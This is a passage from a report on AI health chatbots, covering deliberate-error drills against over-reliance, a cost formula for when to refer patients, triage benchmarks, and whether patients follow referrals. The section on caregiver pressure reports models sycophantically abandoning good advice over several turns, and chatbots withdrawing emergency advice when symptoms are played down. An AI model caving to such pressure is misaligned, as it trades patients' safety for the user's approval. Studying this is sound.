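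In Hunter and colleagues' medical example, an AI drafts doctors' replies to patients' emails and inserts a small but important error in perhaps one email in a thousand. If the doctor tries to send that draft, the system blocks it and flags the doctor as possibly over-reliant. They also show that a model can easily produce convincing errors. When instructed to mislead, GPT-4o mini attributed a heart sound to a narrowed valve and gave a plausible explanation. The sound actually points to a hole between the heart's upper chambers. Hunter and colleagues have not tested whether these drills reduce over-reliance, but they outline a randomised trial with about 150 medical students.

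The method has problems in almost every respect when used with patients. The email system can block a doctor's message before it goes out, but no system can stop a patient from taking a tablet. If researchers reveal the error immediately, they learn little about what the patient would have done, and if they wait, she may come to harm. Doctors are also paid to check the AI's work, whereas patients haven't agreed to do so and may already be frightened.

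Drills are also a poor measure of over-reliance in patients. Hunter and colleagues call a user over-reliant only if she would have solved the problem better on her own. By that standard, a doctor who misses the planted heart error has failed, because doctors are supposed to know the answer, but a patient's miss shows only that she lacks a cardiologist's knowledge. One drill is also a very noisy test. Someone who accepts 20% of wrong answers will fail it one time in five, and someone who accepts 75% will pass it one time in four. Reliable results would take many drills, but at a rate of one per thousand answers, a patient who asks 50 questions a year would get one every 20 years. Raising the rate would mean regularly lying to sick people about their health.

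Even a successful drill may make staff distrust good advice. Hunter and colleagues worry about this and about staff becoming anxious, and they recommend a debriefing afterwards. Patients may react more strongly than staff. One woman Kim and colleagues interviewed was ready to abandon the AI after a single piece of wrong advice, and she might feel the same way if the advice had been planted for a drill.

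Openly fictional practice cases would avoid most of these problems. A patient could work through a few before first choosing an autonomy setting, knowing that some of the answers are wrong. Hunter and colleagues accept a separate training environment when live drills are too dangerous, although people behave less naturally there. A plain warning in advance may also help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 students classified tissue samples for an invented disease with an AI's help, and telling students beforehand how often the AI erred made them less likely to pick up its bias. Every patient can be given both the practice cases and the warning, so neither requires a detector that is wrong about half the people it flags.

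## When the system should refer a patient to a clinician

A vulnerability flag shows at most that a patient might rely too heavily on the AI. Before referring her to a clinician, the system also has to estimate how likely she is to need one, how soon, and whether she would go.

A patient's first message usually gives the system very little information. In an example from *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), a user wrote to ChatGPT-5.5, "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" The reply told her to sit down, listed a dozen accompanying symptoms that would call for an ambulance, went through common causes, and only at the end asked whether she had eaten and could walk steadily. Hua and colleagues think it should have asked for the missing facts straight away, with a brief precaution. If she then reported weakness on one side of her body, she would need emergency care immediately, but if she had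 only skipped a meal and soon felt better, brief self-care advice might be enough.

Their benchmark contains 500 cases, each told in up to three instalments. After each instalment, the right reply is one of four actions: ask for more information, advise self-care, recommend a clinician without urgency, or recommend urgent care. Given only the patient's words, the 11 models tested scored between 31 and 50 out of 100 on a measure that averages performance over the four actions. An instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised the scores of ten models, and the range rose to 47–63. But with that instruction, the models asked for more information in only 33.5% of their replies when that was the right action, and many replies recommended care too early. Another model reduced each reply to a single action before scoring it, so some of the failed replies may have contained the right question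 among other advice.

A triage nurse takes only the history that could change the urgency, such as when the symptom began, whether it is getting worse, and which medicines the patient takes (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, *ELICITED*, 2026). The nurse may then grade the patient on the five-level Emergency Severity Index, which is based on both urgency and the hospital resources the patient will probably use. Nurses sometimes make mistakes, mostly by overestimating urgency. *ELICITED* cites a study of more than five million emergency visits that classified 32.2% as mistriaged, but only 3.3% as under-triaged, meaning that the patient was given too low a level of urgency. Nearly all the other mistriaged visits were over-triaged.

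### What can trigger a referral

The simplest trigger is a list of red flags, such as chest pain or sudden confusion, each of which leads to a referral whatever else the patient writes. Clinicians can check the list, and the system doesn't need to estimate probabilities. UKONS, a British framework for telephone triage of cancer patients, works roughly like this, sorting complaints into red, amber and green. *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* compared three models with UKONS, without instructing them to use it. The models identified every red case, but they tended to send patients on combined therapy for immediate or same-day evaluation even for milder complaints, such as a single episode of vomiting.

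A list of warning signs misses emergencies that show none of them, and chatbots can make the same mistake without a list. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) read the explanations chatbots gave when they missed emergencies. The chatbots had often recognised that the person was deteriorating severely or could no longer protect themselves, but still recommended assessment in a day or two because the person had no active suicidal intent, was not violent, or lacked some other classic marker.

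A risk threshold avoids this problem by referring the patient whenever her estimated chance of needing a clinician is high enough, whatever the combination of signs. This requires a good estimate, and a chatbot's own confidence can't replace it. In the psychiatric test, 95.6% of the confidence ratings were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies.

The system could also refer patients because they are vulnerable, as Kim and colleagues proposed. But vulnerability is hard to detect, and this trigger doesn't depend on what the patient is asking. For example, an exhausted woman who asks whether she can take her calcium tablet with food doesn't need to be referred to a midwife.

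Referral can depend on the stakes of the decision, which are easier to recognise than the patient's state of mind. A developer can decide in advance that certain decisions, such as stopping a prescribed medicine or fixing a delivery date, always go to a clinician. This suits the women in the Delft study who used AI for the delivery decision, since all of them wanted the gynaecologist involved too. But the rule will also refer a woman who has just discussed the same question with her doctor.

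Vulnerability and stakes don't have to be separate triggers. Both can change the level of risk at which a referral becomes worthwhile.

### Deriving a threshold

Let *p* be the chance that the patient needs to see a clinician and *B* the harm that a visit prevents if she does. Let *u* be the chance that the message leads her to go, *v* the cost of a visit, and *a* the harm from the message itself, including worry and the risk that she learns to ignore such messages.

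The message always costs *a*. With probability *u* she goes, which costs *v*, so the expected cost is *a* + *uv*. The referral averts harm only if she both needs a clinician and goes, so the expected benefit is *puB*. (This assumes that patients who need a clinician are no more likely to comply than those who don't.) The benefit exceeds the cost when

*p* > (*a* + *uv*) ÷ (*uB*).

Suppose a visit counts as a loss of 1 unit, the message as 0.1, and a missed case as 100. If half the referred patients go, the threshold is (0.1 + 0.5) ÷ 50, or 1.2%. If only a tenth go, it is (0.1 + 0.1) ÷ 10, or 2%. These numbers and the variations in the table are illustrative.

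| Patient | *B* | *u* | *v* | *a* | Refer above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.2% |
| Less likely to go | 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 2% |
| Frail, so a missed case does three times the harm | 300 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4% |
| Far from a clinic | 100 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.1 | 6% |
| Very anxious, so the message does more harm | 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3% |
| Minor complaint | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 24% |

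Vulnerability therefore doesn't always justify earlier referral. Frailty raises *B*, which lowers the threshold, but poverty, exhaustion or a two-hour drive lowers *u* or raises *v*, which raises it. Applied literally, the formula would make the system refer patients with the worst access to care less readily. A better response is to make it easier for them to go, for example with a phone call or a booked appointment. At a risk of 5%, the referral in the starting example is worth 2.5 − 0.6 = 1.9 units. If *u* falls to 0.1, it is worth only 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. When a patient is unlikely to go, most of the value comes from raising *u*, which is the argument for a handoff.

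The same arithmetic can be used to decide when to ask a question before referring. Suppose 20 of 1,000 dizzy users need a clinician, and the answers to one question identify 50 users, including 18 of those 20. Referring everybody has a net benefit of 1,000 − 600 = 400 units. Referring only the 50 has a net benefit of 900 − 30 = 870, although it misses two people who need a clinician. Asking is worthwhile unless it does each user more than 0.47 units of harm, nearly half as much as a visit. With a suspected stroke, the delay could easily do that much harm, so the system should refer the patient first and ask afterwards.

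To grade urgency, the system can compare going to the emergency department now with seeing a doctor tomorrow. It sends a message in either case, so if patients would follow both equally often, the threshold does not depend on *a* or *u*. It is *v* ÷ *B*, where *v* is the extra cost of the emergency visit and *B* is the extra harm averted by going now. With *v* = 5 and *B* = 100, the system should choose the emergency department when the chance of an emergency is above 5%.

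These thresholds are so low that ordinary uncertainty about a serious condition, meaning a risk somewhere between 5% and 50%, is far above them. In that range the system should refer the patient unless a quick answer could settle the matter. Telling a risk of 0.5% from one of 3% is harder, and a chatbot that reports "high" confidence almost every time can't do it. The formula is probably more useful to the people who write referral rules, because they can estimate *p* from the outcomes of earlier patients with similar complaints.

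### How well current systems judge urgency

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, partly to recommend how urgently users should follow up with a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested it within weeks and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They ran each version under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, barriers to care, and whether family or friends played down the symptoms. Three physicians had set the correct level of urgency for each case: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

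Half of the 60 cases had a single correct triage level. On these, ChatGPT Health did well at the two middle levels of urgency and badly at the highest and lowest. It was right 93% of the time when the patient should see a doctor within weeks and 77% of the time when the patient should see one within 24–48 hours. But in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it under-triaged the patient, always recommending care within 24–48 hours. In 83 of 128 responses for patients who could stay at home (65%), it over-triaged them, usually recommending a scheduled visit and never the emergency department.

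The widely reported 52% miss rate comes from only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In one explanation, ChatGPT Health identified an early sign that the patient wasn't ventilating well, then discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences. In a supplementary test, it missed none of 128 textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis. It seems to recognise well-known emergencies but struggle when the danger lies in how the illness is developing.

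Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the same 60 cases on six general models, but not on ChatGPT Health. Under the original instructions, which made the models choose A, B, C or D and did not let them ask questions, the models under-triaged in 17% of their responses to emergency cases. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer in prose, the figure rose to 50%. With the rewritten cases and a forced letter, it was 21%. In every prose response counted as a miss, the model told the patient to see somebody soon, typically the same day, and often to go to the emergency department if a reading was high. A physician who audited some of the replies did not agree that the asthma case required the emergency department.

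Their criticism of the 52% figure is convincing, but they overstate how reassuring the prose replies are. About 60% of those replies made the more urgent step depend on something the model didn't know, such as the patient's blood sugar. That works if she has a meter, uses it and reports the result. A patient who is alone, confused or exhausted may not do this, so a conditional referral protects her much less than a plain instruction to get care.

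In psychiatric triage, chatbots missed fewer emergencies but raised many more false alarms. Weilnhammer and colleagues gave 15 chatbots 112 cases, each in one long message containing every relevant fact. The chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies, with a wide confidence interval of 1.8% to 15.9%, and 97% of all their errors were rating a case as too urgent. They were right in only about a fifth of cases that required an assessment within a week. Clinicians also found these cases difficult, and two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time.

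Fixed safeguards can also fail, because a red-flag rule is predictable only if the software recognises the flags consistently. ChatGPT Health has a banner that directs people in crisis to a suicide helpline. When Ramaswamy and colleagues told it about a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses. When they added normal laboratory results, it appeared in none, although the danger was the same. It appeared in only four of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts, and more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for those who did.

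Tests of later models show lower error rates, but not negligible ones. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used questions about breathing problems and found under-triage in 4.7% of replies from ChatGPT-5.5, 9.3% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.3% from Grok 4.1. Over-triage was between 5% and 7%. On the high-risk questions alone, under-triage rose to 8%, 16% and 22%. *Large language models for late-life depression* tested cases of depression in older adults, who are vulnerable in several ways. ChatGPT under-triaged 10% of these cases, Gemini 15.6% and the Chinese chatbot Doubao 22.2%. When a case called for a crisis response, even ChatGPT gave a complete one only 40% of the time. The tests differ too much in cases and scoring to show a trend, and newer models may do better.

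Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured potential harm rather than urgency. They based 100 cases on real requests from primary care doctors to specialists, and had physicians rate 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm each would do. They checked which of these actions each AI system recommended. Following the AI's plan exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

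More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a critical test. This matters for referral because a patient might question a strange drug but is unlikely to notice that the AI left out a follow-up appointment. The rates don't apply directly to patients, since the questions came from doctors. The automatic grader was also strict and often counted an action as omitted when the AI had only implied it.

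The study also casts some doubt on the size of *B*, because a referral averts harm only if the clinician does better than the AI. In a randomised trial within the study, 101 generalist physicians wrote better plans with GPT-5.4 than without AI, but still scored below the leading models working alone. On a specialist question, a family doctor may know no more than the chatbot. But the trial scored only written plans, and a doctor can also examine the patient, order tests and prescribe.

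### When the patient doesn't want to go

Most of these tests end after one reply, but real patients reply in turn. *SIM-UT* (2026) simulated conversations with triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and the medical model MedGemma. The chatbots correctly identified emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy and reduced movement of the baby, but withdrew their advice and ended the conversation when the simulated user played the symptom down ("literally just a tiny amount"). Other simulated users mentioned a wasted trip or reassurance they had found online.

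A report that the bleeding has nearly stopped is evidence about *p*, though perhaps not enough to cancel the referral. A complaint about the trip is evidence about *u* and *v*, but not about whether the patient is ill. In the starting example, a drop in *u* from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the threshold only from 1.2% to 2%, so a woman with a 5% risk who would rather stay at home is still well above the threshold. She may refuse to go, but her reluctance is no reason for the system to tell her that she doesn't need to.

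In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (October 2026), Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues tested models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of good advice. They used 450 cases in which someone asks on behalf of an elderly parent, a child or an animal. In some conversations the caregiver simply asked what to do, and in others, with the same medical facts, she kept asking for a specific worse option over five turns. The researchers counted the cases in which a model first answered well but ended up making an inappropriate recommendation.

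| Model | Neutral caregiver | Caregiver wants the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |

The models seldom gave way in the first reply. Claude Sonnet 5 had switched in 7% of cases after one turn and 42% after two, so a test that stops at the first reply would miss most of the switches. The models also gave way on decisions about referral and care coordination. When a caregiver wanted the worse option, GPT-5.6 Sol maintained appropriate care in 83% of these cases and Kimi K2.5 in 56%.

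Practical objections were especially effective. GPT-5.6 Sol's switch rate rose from 34% to 65% when the caregiver also stressed that the recommended care was hard to manage. This is worrying because patients with little money or no transport have good reason to raise such objections. ChatGPT Health seemed more robust to them, since Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect from mentioning insurance, transport or work. Reassurance from family or friends did affect it in borderline cases, where the share of changed recommendations rose from 3% to 13%. But those tests used single messages, which are easier to withstand than a caregiver who keeps pressing.

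The problem also occurs when the patient makes the same request as the caregiver. Mishra and colleagues tested this in 112 of the elder-care cases. A preference for the worse option raised switching by 35 percentage points when it came from the patient and 33 when it came from the caregiver, a difference well within the margin of error.

The effect may be smaller than these figures, because a language model judged the replies. Two medical trainees who reviewed a sample also saw more switching when the caregiver wanted the worse option, but the gap was 17 to 20 percentage points, compared with 47 in the language model's ratings of the same conversations.

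Instructing the models to put the patient's care first while acknowledging the caregiver's wishes helped somewhat. In the children's cases, it cut switching from 57% to 42% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 40% to 32% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer could go further and keep urgent referrals outside the model's control. Once a red flag triggered a referral, it would stay on the screen until the patient declined it or a clinician removed it, and nothing the patient said to the model could withdraw it.

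Two lawsuits filed in 2026 allege that ChatGPT discouraged or replaced care that a patient needed. In one, filed in July, Scott Winters of Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, he alleges that the chatbot discouraged him from seeking medical help before he nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. OpenAI says that the chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals.

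In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy who had died earlier in the year also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Both accounts are allegations, and neither is evidence of how often such things happen. A stakes trigger could cover the situation in the epilepsy complaint, because the system can refer a patient who asks to reduce anti-seizure medication without estimating that patient's risk. A physician quoted by Tanatarova (2026), in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, gives a similar rule that patients should never use AI to change or stop a medicine without speaking to a pharmacist or doctor.

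### When the system refers too often

A developer who wants to avoid such lawsuits might have the system refer almost everybody. Each unnecessary referral usually does little harm, but there could be many. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure of about 40 million people using ChatGPT Health daily. If 1% of them received an unnecessary referral each day and half of those people followed it, clinics would have about 200,000 extra visits a day.

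Those visits affect other patients. Hua and colleagues cite research that links crowded emergency departments to delayed care and worse outcomes, so *v* should include harm to patients who wait longer. If that raises *v* from 1 to 3, the threshold in the starting example rises from 1.2% to 3.2%. Unnecessary care can also harm the patient who receives it. For example, Wu and colleagues class referral to the emergency room for an uncomplicated urinary tract infection as an inappropriate or harmful action.

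People may also learn to ignore warnings. The evidence Hua and colleagues cite comes from clinicians, who override a large share of medication alerts, and patients may react differently. But even a small effect matters. Suppose each needless referral makes a patient one percentage point less likely to follow a later one, and there is a 10% chance that she will need that later referral. With *B* = 100, the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.10 × 100 = 0.1 units, which equals the value of *a* in the starting example. If she became five points less likely to follow it, *a* would be 0.5 and the threshold 2%.

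Accuracy scores can hide over-referral. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports that six models were right 89% of the time, but half of its 50 cases required immediate emergency care, so a program that sent everybody to the emergency department would have scored 50%. Emergencies are much rarer among ordinary chatbot users, and the same program would be wrong about them nearly every time. Developers should report under-referral and over-referral separately, and estimate both for the mix of patients who will use the system.

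Better information can reduce unnecessary referrals. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added test results and other findings to the cases of patients who could stay at home, over-triage fell from 95% to 34%. The extra findings did not reduce missed emergencies, which went from 47% to 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. A woman with a blood pressure cuff at home could give the system a reading before it decides whether to refer her to the midwife, but if her symptoms justify a referral, the system should refer her even when the reading is reassuring.

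## Whether patients follow a referral

A referral helps only if the patient acts on it. In the threshold formula, *u* is the probability that the patient does, and most of the worked examples set it to one half. In studies of real referrals, the share of patients who went ranged from none to about two thirds, and much of the difference seems to depend on how much work is left to the patient.

Suppose the pregnant woman with rising blood pressure tells the AI that she has a severe headache. The table lists five ways to refer her, starting with the least helpful.

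| Design | What she gets | What she still has to do | Where she is likely to drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "This is not medical advice" | Decide whether she needs care, from whom and how soon | She never thinks it applies to her |
| Specific advice | "This could be pre-eclampsia. Call the maternity unit now" | Find the number, call and travel | Between agreeing and calling |
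| Number or booking link | The same, with a button that places the call | Tap, wait for an answer, explain and travel | At the tap, or in the queue |
| Handoff | A midwife receives her case and calls her | Pick up and travel | She refuses to share her case, or misses the call |
| Clinician approval | The AI takes her history and a midwife sends the advice | Finish the questions, wait and act on the reply | Before the reply arrives |

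A patient who is only advised to see a clinician has to read the advice, accept it, contact somebody, get an appointment she can reach and afford, and turn up. If nobody would have gone without the message, *u* is the product of the chances of passing each step. With invented chances of 90%, 70%, 60%, 80% and 90%, *u* is 27%, although no step loses more than 40% of the patients who reach it. If the system makes contact for her and this raises the chance of passing that step from 60% to 95%, *u* rises to 43%.

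Patients who would have gone anyway don't count towards *u*. If 42% go after the system tells them to, but 20% would have gone regardless, *u* is 22%. Most of the studies below report only the total share who went, equivalent to the 42% here, so they tend to make referral look more effective than it is.

### Disclaimers and warnings

Denecke and Gabarron's survey attached a disclaimer to seven of the 15 chatbot replies and asked participants whether they would seek a second opinion. Between 50% and 89% said yes after a reply with a disclaimer. Without one, the range was 41% to 89%, although other percentages in the paper imply that the 41% should be at least 63%. The highest figure with a disclaimer was for a reply that told the user to ignore heartburn because it is "never dangerous". Most participants recognised that advice as wrong, so the advice probably worried them more than the disclaimer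 did.

The wrong reply about a headache suggested eye strain or dehydration and had no disclaimer. Although 35.7% of participants accepted it as accurate, 73.9% would have sought a second opinion, so at least 9% believed the reply and still wanted it checked. The survey can't isolate the effect of a disclaimer because Denecke and Gabarron did not test every combination of accuracy, tone and disclaimers. The wording of the disclaimers also varied, and all participants saw the replies in the same order.

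A randomised experiment produced results more favourable to warnings. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, asked 768 Chinese college students to imagine that their university had introduced a mental health chatbot. Half read a warning that it could not replace diagnosis, psychotherapy or crisis care, and that they should contact professionals or emergency services if their distress was severe or urgent. Half, chosen independently, read a privacy assurance. The averages below combine students who did and didn't read the assurance.

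| Score (1 to 5) | No warning | Warning | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the chatbot's limits | 3.37 | 4.01 | 0.96 |
| Self-rated risk of over-reliance | 3.07 | 2.54 | about −0.7 |
| Intention to seek professional help | 3.37 | 3.87 | about 0.7 |

The randomised warning caused all three differences. The paper's abstract instead uses a statistical model to link greater awareness of the limits to less over-reliance (a standardised coefficient of −0.35) and more help-seeking (0.35). These links are weaker evidence because the researchers randomly assigned the warning but not the awareness. A naturally cautious student might score high on awareness and low on over-reliance whatever she had read.

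Even the randomised effects are hard to interpret. The imaginary chatbot gave no advice, so students had no wrong answer to accept or reject. They read that severe distress calls for a professional and immediately afterwards said whether they would contact one if their distress became severe, so some who agreed may simply have been repeating the warning. The experiment shows that students read and understood a clear warning, but not that they would remember it weeks later, after a reassuring conversation. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing the warning again when a user mentions severe distress or a medical decision, which would make it more like specific advice.

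### What gets lost in the conversation

Specific advice includes the reason for seeking care, whom to see and by when. The system can give the right advice only if the patient has told it enough, and she then has to find the important sentence in a long reply. The Oxford-led trial *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean and colleagues, measured how much goes wrong at these two steps. It used ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to gallstones, with 1,298 British adults. Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, describes it as the largest user study yet of chatbots giving the public medical advice.

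Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, as a control, whatever source they would normally use at home. Participants had to say what might be wrong in a medical scenario and what level of care they needed. When the models worked alone from the full scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

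In diagnosis, the models' own errors reduced accuracy by only 5 percentage points, while the conversation with users reduced it by about 60. In choosing the level of care, which matters more for referral, the models' errors reduced accuracy by 44 points and the conversation by at least another 12. Better models should make fewer errors, but they won't necessarily reduce the loss from conversation. Some users left out symptoms that would have changed the answer. In most conversations the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, but often alongside wrong ones, and users couldn't tell which to take seriously.

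The participants were healthy people acting out a scenario, and a patient in pain might describe her symptoms either more or less fully. The models are also about two years old. But Bean and colleagues found that neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these failures, which is a reason to distrust the more favourable results from simulated conversations. A system can at least give the referral first, separately from other advice, and ask the patient to say in her own words what she will do.

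### How many people go when told to

The best records of what people do after remote advice come from telephone helplines. Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues (2022), in *To what extent do callers follow the advice given*, linked London calls to NHS 111, England's non-emergency helpline, with records of urgent and emergency care from 2013 to 2017. They counted a caller as following the advice if the next service the caller used for the same complaint matched the advice. Callers did so in 49% of cases.

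| Advice | Followed it | Used a different service or called again | No service recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance sent | 69% | 21% | 10% |
| Go to the emergency department | 42% | 23% | 34% |
| Primary or community care | 35% | 11% | 54% |
| Self-care | 83% | 17% | (counts as following) |

Callers followed self-care advice most often, but anyone who did nothing after the call counted as following it. The rate for primary care advice is probably too low because the records cover out-of-hours doctors but not ordinary daytime surgeries. This may also be why callers seemed to follow advice less often during working hours (42%) than outside them (52%). The missing surgery records do not affect the rate for emergency department advice, and a third of the callers given that advice had no recorded contact with any service. All of these rates exclude the two thirds of calls with no recorded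 advice.

Some callers who stayed at home were right to do so. Nakubulwa and colleagues suggest that the helpline may overestimate urgency, and patients can get better after a call. Not following a referral is under-reliance only if the referral was right. But in earlier studies, callers' most common reasons for not following one included remembering different advice from what the helpline had recorded. A chatbot could prevent some of this by keeping the referral on the screen and sending a reminder an hour later.

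People also overstate how often they follow advice. In a postal survey that Nakubulwa and colleagues cite, more than 80% of NHS 111 users said they had complied. *A scoping review on the use and usefulness of online symptom checkers* reports compliance rates of 88% for the telephone service and 67.5% for its online version, and both figures look high compared with the linked records. Follow-up of online tools is often very limited. *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* describes a Dutch website where 20 of 35 people who answered a later survey had followed its advice.

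Some patients also seek more care than they were advised to. In *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice*, Lewis, Stone and colleagues (2021) found that 11% of patients in Yorkshire and the Humber whom NHS 111 had told to look after themselves or seek primary care went to an emergency department. A chatbot that correctly tells patients they don't need emergency care therefore won't prevent every unnecessary visit.

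Most of the available figures for chatbots measure whether users intend to follow a referral, and for urgent referrals they are low. Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, compared two versions of a free symptom checker made by Infermedica, the company they work for. One version used a fixed questionnaire and the other used a language model to chat with users, both with the same medical reasoning engine. Among users told to go to the emergency room, 23.7% of chat users intended to go, compared with 10.5% of questionnaire users. Among those told to call an ambulance, 11.5% and 4.9% respectively intended to do so.

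The chat version may be more persuasive, but users chose which version to use, so those who chose the chat may have been more willing to listen from the start. Response rates also differed, with 31% of users answering the question about their plans after the chat and only 6% after the questionnaire.

Advice changes what a patient does only if it differs from what the patient already planned. In *A multinational survey of patient utilization*, another study of automated triage, 27.9% of users said they would follow a recommendation that differed from their own plan. When patients in a British surgery's waiting room tried the symptom checker Ada, 86% said it had not changed their decision (*Patients' Utilization and Perception of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Symptom Assessment*). These patients were unusually hard to redirect because they had already come to the surgery. Even so, both results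 suggest that *u* is well below the share of patients who do what the advice recommends.

### Phone numbers, links and objections

A referral can go a step further by giving the patient something to tap, but many chatbots did not do this even for suicidal users. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* found that only three of seven chatbots gave a specific crisis number to call. In two of those three, the number came two messages after the user had mentioned suicide, and the user could not tap it to call. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework*, a 2026 review of six apps, found that all six made users describe their distress in a chat before showing them crisis services. Three relied on outside websites for this information, so a broken link could leave a person in crisis without it.

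A system can also ask patients why they don't want to call a crisis service. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, tested this on Koko, an online peer-support service that Morris had co-founded. Software and human moderators identified 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis. All of them saw a list of crisis services. The treatment group also had to say how likely they were to use it, and those who weren't "very likely" to could choose their objection from a menu and read a short answer. The most common objections were that they just wanted to chat (53%) and that they didn't want the police to come (43%). Users who chose the objection about the police read that fewer than 1% of helpline calls are followed by an emergency visit.

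Several hours later, 48.9% of the treatment group said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the control group. Only 41% of participants answered this follow-up. If everyone who didn't answer had used no service, the rates would be 20.5% and 16.1%, so the intervention raised use by about 4 to 9 percentage points. Part of the increase may have come from asking people how likely they were to call, since the control group never got that question. Answers to that question also predicted behaviour poorly, because 43% of those who had said they were unlikely to use a service reported at follow-up that they had used one.

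Van der Burgt (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, tested the same idea in a Dutch trial that measured clicks as well as intentions. The participants were visitors to a helpline's website who had severe suicidal thoughts but did not expect to call. Half got a message tailored to their objection, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help, and the others got the usual general advice. Both groups began at about 2.4 on a five-point scale of how likely they were to contact the helpline. Afterwards the group with the tailored message averaged 2.78 and the control group 2.55, a significant difference. But only 33.1% of the group with the tailored message used the link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tailored message would have seemed successful if the trial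 had measured only intentions, as Zhang and colleagues did.

Both groups in the Dutch trial clicked through for help more often than ordinary visitors to the website. About a third of those who finished the trial chose the helpline when the last screen offered two buttons, "exit" and "helpline", whereas normally fewer than 10% of people who take the website's self-test go on to the contact page. The comparison isn't randomised, and people who finish a study may be more cooperative than other visitors. Still, it suggests that showing people the next step on screen may lead more of them to take it than giving them a better argument would.

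Repetition doesn't seem to make up for a weak referral. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) followed 74 adults with recent suicidal thoughts for two weeks. The tool appeared 221 times to 36 participants, who opened and answered it 87% of the time. None of them reported using a crisis service afterwards. Their most common reasons were that it wouldn't help, that they wanted to cope alone, or that it would take too much time or effort.

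This result is less discouraging than it looks, because the researchers set the trigger very low, at a rating of 2 out of 10 for suicidal intent, and some participants may not have needed a crisis line. With 36 people, a result of zero is also consistent with a true rate of up to 8%. But the 87% figure shows that it would be misleading to judge a referral by whether people open it.

### Handoffs

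Talking to a human first doesn't guarantee that a patient will follow a referral. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2014) cites a study by Gould and colleagues in which only 35% of suicidal callers given a new mental health referral had made or kept an appointment two to four weeks later. In *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking*, 48.6% of users of krisenchat, a German-language counselling service for young people, said they had contacted the person or service that the counsellor recommended. In both cases, patients had to make the next contact themselves.

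A handoff removes that step. The London records allow a rough comparison, because NHS 111 staff could send an ambulance themselves but generally left callers to make their own way to the emergency department. About 90% of patients sent an ambulance had further contact with a health service other than the helpline, compared with 65% of those told to go to the emergency department. Part of this gap must exist because people who need an ambulance are sicker and more frightened. A randomised trial comparing a chatbot's handoff with a plain referral would show how much the connection itself adds, but none seems to have been published yet. Zhang and colleagues list buttons that connect the user to a human among the features that still need testing.

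The table collects the rates. They measure different things, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Referral | What the study counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance sent by telephone helpline (Nakubulwa and colleagues) | Recorded ambulance contact | 69% |
| Told by telephone to go to the emergency department (Nakubulwa and colleagues) | Recorded visit | 42% |
| Told by symptom-checker chat to go to the emergency room (Marecka and colleagues) | Intention | 24% |
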